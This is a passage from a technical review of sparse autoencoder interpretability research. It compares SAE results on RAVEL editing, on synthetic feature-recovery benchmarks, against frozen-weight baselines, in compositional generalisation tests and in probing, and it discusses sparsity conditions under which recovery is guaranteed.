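SAEs have since done better on RAVEL. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE's Cause score was 0.676, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. The 2024 results came from a different model, so the scores are not directly comparable, but this SAE clearly beats an edit that does nothing. Repeating the test with new random seeds barely changed the overall score, although differences in Cause below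 about 0.075 could be noise. Chanin also points out that nobody can check RAVEL against known true features, because it needs a real language model.

A higher score doesn't necessarily come from better-learned latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with part of their weights frozen score about as well as fully trained ones. Reducing feature splitting and absorption doesn't necessarily raise the score either. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a training term that reduces both, but its SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones.

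The clearest recent gain comes from changing how the code is computed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that repeatedly revises the probability that each latent is on. In the earlier example of interference, a positive sentence in the present tense got a false tense score of 0.6. In this procedure, once sentiment accounts for the whole embedding, no part of the embedding is left as evidence for tense, so the probability of tense falls. Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder based on one weighted sum can't compute the correct probability for every input when a latent's direction partly overlaps another's.

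On Gemma-2-2B, their method scored higher on RAVEL than all the SAEs they compared it with. Its score kept improving as they increased the number of latents from about 16,000 to 524,000, while the other SAEs largely levelled off. Extra latents may therefore separate attributes better when the method for finding the code can use them. The method also changes how the dictionary learns rare features, so the RAVEL result alone doesn't show which change was responsible for the higher score.

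## Recovering known features from synthetic data

RAVEL can't show whether an SAE has found the features that a language model uses, because nobody knows what those features are. Synthetic data avoid this problem. A researcher picks a set of feature directions and makes each embedding by adding up a few of them with random strengths. The SAE trains on the embeddings alone, and the researcher then compares its dictionary with the true directions.

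In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic embeddings from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per embedding. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one decoder direction.

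When all features were equally common, the plain TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 features. In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in a hundred. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

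The spread of feature frequencies helps explain how the figures of 71% and 9% can both be true. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct fairly well from common features alone. The result for equally common features is more damaging, because those SAEs reconstructed two thirds of the variance from directions that matched almost no true feature.

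The test is also hard. The formula for non-linear recovery, $k\ln(m/k)$, gives 101 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, so 100 dimensions leave no margin. A one-pass readout is even less likely to succeed. If every active feature has strength 1, the interference at each readout has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would wrongly mark about 420 absent features as active, even if the readout used the true feature directions.

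Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. But BatchTopK applies almost the same limit. A gap of 99.9% against 0.1% between such similar methods suggests that the weaker SAEs got stuck during training and that sparse codes can, in principle, recover the features.

### Nested and correlated features

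Independent random features are simpler than real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features.

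Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the features that their latents matched. Linear probes trained with labels scored 0.974. Some of this gap comes from feature hedging, which is caused by the small number of latents. Curved features such as weekdays can't explain the gap, because every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction.

Korznikov and colleagues tested their own SAEs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last. The two groups measured recovery differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, but the reversal for Matryoshka still suggests that training details matter about as much as the type of SAE.

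On the benchmark, SAEs that used matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but recovered the features poorly. Like the alternative encoder that Vompa tested, matching pursuit picks latents one at a time to fit the part of the embedding that earlier picks have not reconstructed. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched fewer of the true features.

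The earlier example of tense, formality and sentiment shows how this can happen. A formal past-tense sentence is at (1, 1). Matching pursuit first picks sentiment, along (0.6, 0.8), because its score of 1.4 is the highest. That leaves a remainder of (0.16, −0.12), so a latent for an absent feature accounts for 98% of the squared length. Matching pursuit has no step for removing a latent it has picked.

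In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated gene activity in cells through a chain of hidden variables, compressed the results with an ordinary autoencoder, and trained SAEs on its embeddings. These embeddings were not constructed as sums of features. SAE latents almost perfectly matched the simulated gene counts and the variables that directly generated them, but no single latent matched the variables at the start of the chain. Standard methods such as principal component analysis identified the variables about as well as the SAEs. An SAE may therefore find the properties that an embedding encodes most directly but miss the factors that produced them.

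### Autoencoders with random parts

The true features in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some weights were frozen or constrained, using Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. The frozen-decoder version keeps its random dictionary directions and trains only the encoder and biases. The frozen-encoder version trains the thresholds and decoder but keeps its random encoder weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each latent. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

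The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

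*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* summarises its comparison of baselines with fully trained sparse autoencoders as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the baseline editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, and neither decoder does well on both tasks.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point anywhere. If that component points along a true feature, the latent's cosine with the feature is about 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given feature,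 but this doesn't rule out learning the feature through the perpendicular component. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, and with fully frozen directions it was 0.55.

Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across three training runs each on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. Outside the Gemma layer in the table, the close editing scores mean little because the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53, barely above the score for an edit that does nothing.

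The interpretability result is harder to dismiss. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test like that of O'Neill and colleagues, in which one language model labelled each latent and another predicted from the label which texts would activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same for GPT-2, although the random model's latents didn't reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different seed. A random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, so its latents can probably respond to recognisable words even if the network has learned nothing.

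An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version concludes that standard tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which it presents as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion much better.

Chanin's audit of the same tests supports this. On synthetic data, classifiers that used 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, while the average cosine between matched learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test that removes a misleading correlation ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on the standard form of the test that disables a classifier for one class showed no relation to how well the dictionary matched the true directions.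 The earlier comparisons of Matryoshka weightings and of more stable SAEs relied partly on these two tests, so those comparisons deserve less weight.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether methods still work when familiar features appear in new combinations. Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, at most two of which are active at a time. Suppose the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are between 0 and 1. The training data include features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3 together. The task is to predict whether $z_1$ is above 0.5.

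A linear probe can do this perfectly on the training data. With weights (1, 0.58), its output for an embedding $x$ is

$$(1,\,0.58)\cdot x = z_1 - z_3$$

The probe's output equals $z_1$ when feature 3 is absent and is never positive when feature 1 is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all of these cases correctly. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the probe subtracts the strength of feature 3 from that of feature 1. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give an output of 0.2, so the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, its accuracy on this new combination is 62.5%.

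No other linear probe can classify all three combinations correctly. Strengths of (0.6, 1, 0) give the embedding (0.1, 0.87), and strengths of (0.6, 0, 1) give (0.1, −0.87); the label is yes for both. Their midpoint, (0.1, 0), is the embedding for feature 1 alone at a strength of 0.1, where the label is no. A straight line can't separate two points from their midpoint, so no linear probe can reproduce the label, even though it is a threshold on a single feature.

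If strengths can't be negative, sparse coding recovers the new combination's true strengths, (0.8, 0, 0.6). The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the embedding. But adding any amount raises the sum of the strengths above 1.4, and subtracting any amount makes feature 2 negative, so the true code is the one with the smallest sum. A one-pass encoder whose rows are the true directions outputs (0.5, 0, 0.2) instead.

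In a larger experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at a time. Feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the list during training, and only with features from the other half during the test. The table shows how well each method's code correlated with the true feature strengths, after the best one-to-one matching, and how accurately a classifier could then predict the label for new combinations. The learned-dictionary and probe figures are for training sets of about 1,000 inputs or more.

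| Method | Match with true features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true dictionary | at least 0.95 | about 97% |
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | about 0.98 | 88% |
| Linear probe on the embedding | not comparable | 68% |
| SAEs | below 0.1 to 0.45 | below the probe |

As the training data grew from 100 to 100,000 inputs, the ReLU and TopK SAEs improved only slightly, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary needed only about 1,000 inputs to find nearly all the features.

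That advantage disappeared at 10,000 features. The match for sparse coding with a learned dictionary fell to about 0.3, and its accuracy fell below the probe's. With the true dictionary, accuracy stayed near 97%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main unsolved problem. But they kept the training set at 5,000 inputs, so each feature occurred only about five times. In the smaller experiment, each feature occurred about ten times in 100 inputs, and the match was also low, at about 0.5. A shortage of data could therefore explain much of the decline.

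### The dictionary or the encoder?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. To separate the two, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with sparse coding. This hardly helped. The match with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75–0.95 for sparse coding that learned its own dictionary. Starting the sparse coding from the SAE's code made no difference.

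The learned directions were often far from the true ones. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between them was about 0.2–0.35. A TopK SAE with the correct number of active latents picked a correct one 3% of the time. Rescaling the decoder columns didn't help, so the error was in their directions, not their lengths.

TopK with 100 features is an exception, because its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. Its directions had a cosine of about 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with this dictionary reached a match of 0.87. The SAE's own codes scored about 0.35–0.45 in the experiment that varied the amount of data. An appendix to the same paper also gives the encoder as the cause of a gap that remained when the embedding had more dimensions. That comparison changes the dictionary and the encoder together, so it doesn't show which is responsible. A bad dictionary seems to limit most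 of these SAEs, and a better encoder helps only once the dictionary is good.

### Probing real activations

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents and compared them with logistic regression on the original activations. According to Chanin, the SAE classifiers did worse when labels were scarce or noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. This result fits the advice of Mueller and colleagues to use labels when they are available.

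Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such results are evidence against current SAEs but not against sparse coding. They repeated the probing test on eight text-classification datasets, using every entry of each code. On Pythia-70M, classifiers were 92.2% accurate on both SAE codes and raw activations, and 92.4% accurate on codes from sparse coding with a learned dictionary. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B, where both codes had 16,384 entries.

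| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | 95.8% |
| Raw activations | 95.6% |
| TopK SAE | 94.6% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors. Its lead over raw activations was only 0.2 points, and it beat them on six of the eight datasets. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on 50,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, so the comparison between sparse coding and the SAE may not show what a well-trained SAE can do.

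These tests don't show whether attributes have their own latents, because the classifier can combine thousands of entries. When Chanin limited classifiers to a few latents of a public Gemma SAE, average accuracy over 113 datasets was 76% with one latent and 80% with five. The datasets also don't withhold combinations of concepts, which is the setting where sparse coding had its clearest advantage on synthetic data. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark of natural text withholds such combinations.

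### When an SAE is certain to succeed

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that SAEs recover the true features if those features are extremely sparse. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. As the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, using the true feature directions as weights minimises the reconstruction error, and the code equals the features' true strengths. If there are exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The proof works because almost every input that contains any feature contains only one, so active features do not interfere with each other.

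Cui and colleagues describe features that shrink or vanish when there is less sparsity. In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the code records them as 0.2 and 0. The SAE isn't responsible for this loss, because the stronger feature alone, at a strength of 0.2, would give the same embedding. The example with features 120 degrees apart is fairer, because sparse coding could recover their strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 exactly, while the one-pass encoder reduced them to 0.5 and 0.2.

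The sparsity condition applies to the whole input, so it is much stricter than it may sound. With a thousand independent features, each absent 99% of the time, an input still has ten active features on average. That average has to fall to about 0.1 before only one in twenty of the inputs with any active features has more than one.

The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can meet this condition. The synthetic experiment by Cui and colleagues had 200 features in 20 dimensions, five times this limit. Each latent still responded to fewer true features as the data became sparser, so the trend seems to hold outside the conditions of the proof.

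Real embeddings almost certainly fail the sparsity condition. Every sentence in the four-attribute dataset has a voice, a tense, a sentiment and a domain, and an abstract about Gaussian processes is also about machine learning. The number of active latents in a trained SAE is a design choice, so we can't use it to count the features present. But even the lowest plausible number of features in a sentence is far above 0.1.

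For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error toward dimensions that seem to mix fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised automatic interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The gain is weak evidence of better recovery, because partly random SAEs score within about 3 points of trained ones on a similar test.

Extreme sparsity guarantees recovery but isn't necessary for it. The TopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the directions when 20 features were active at a time. But those features were independent and equally common. When their frequencies varied, the same type of SAE missed more than half of them.
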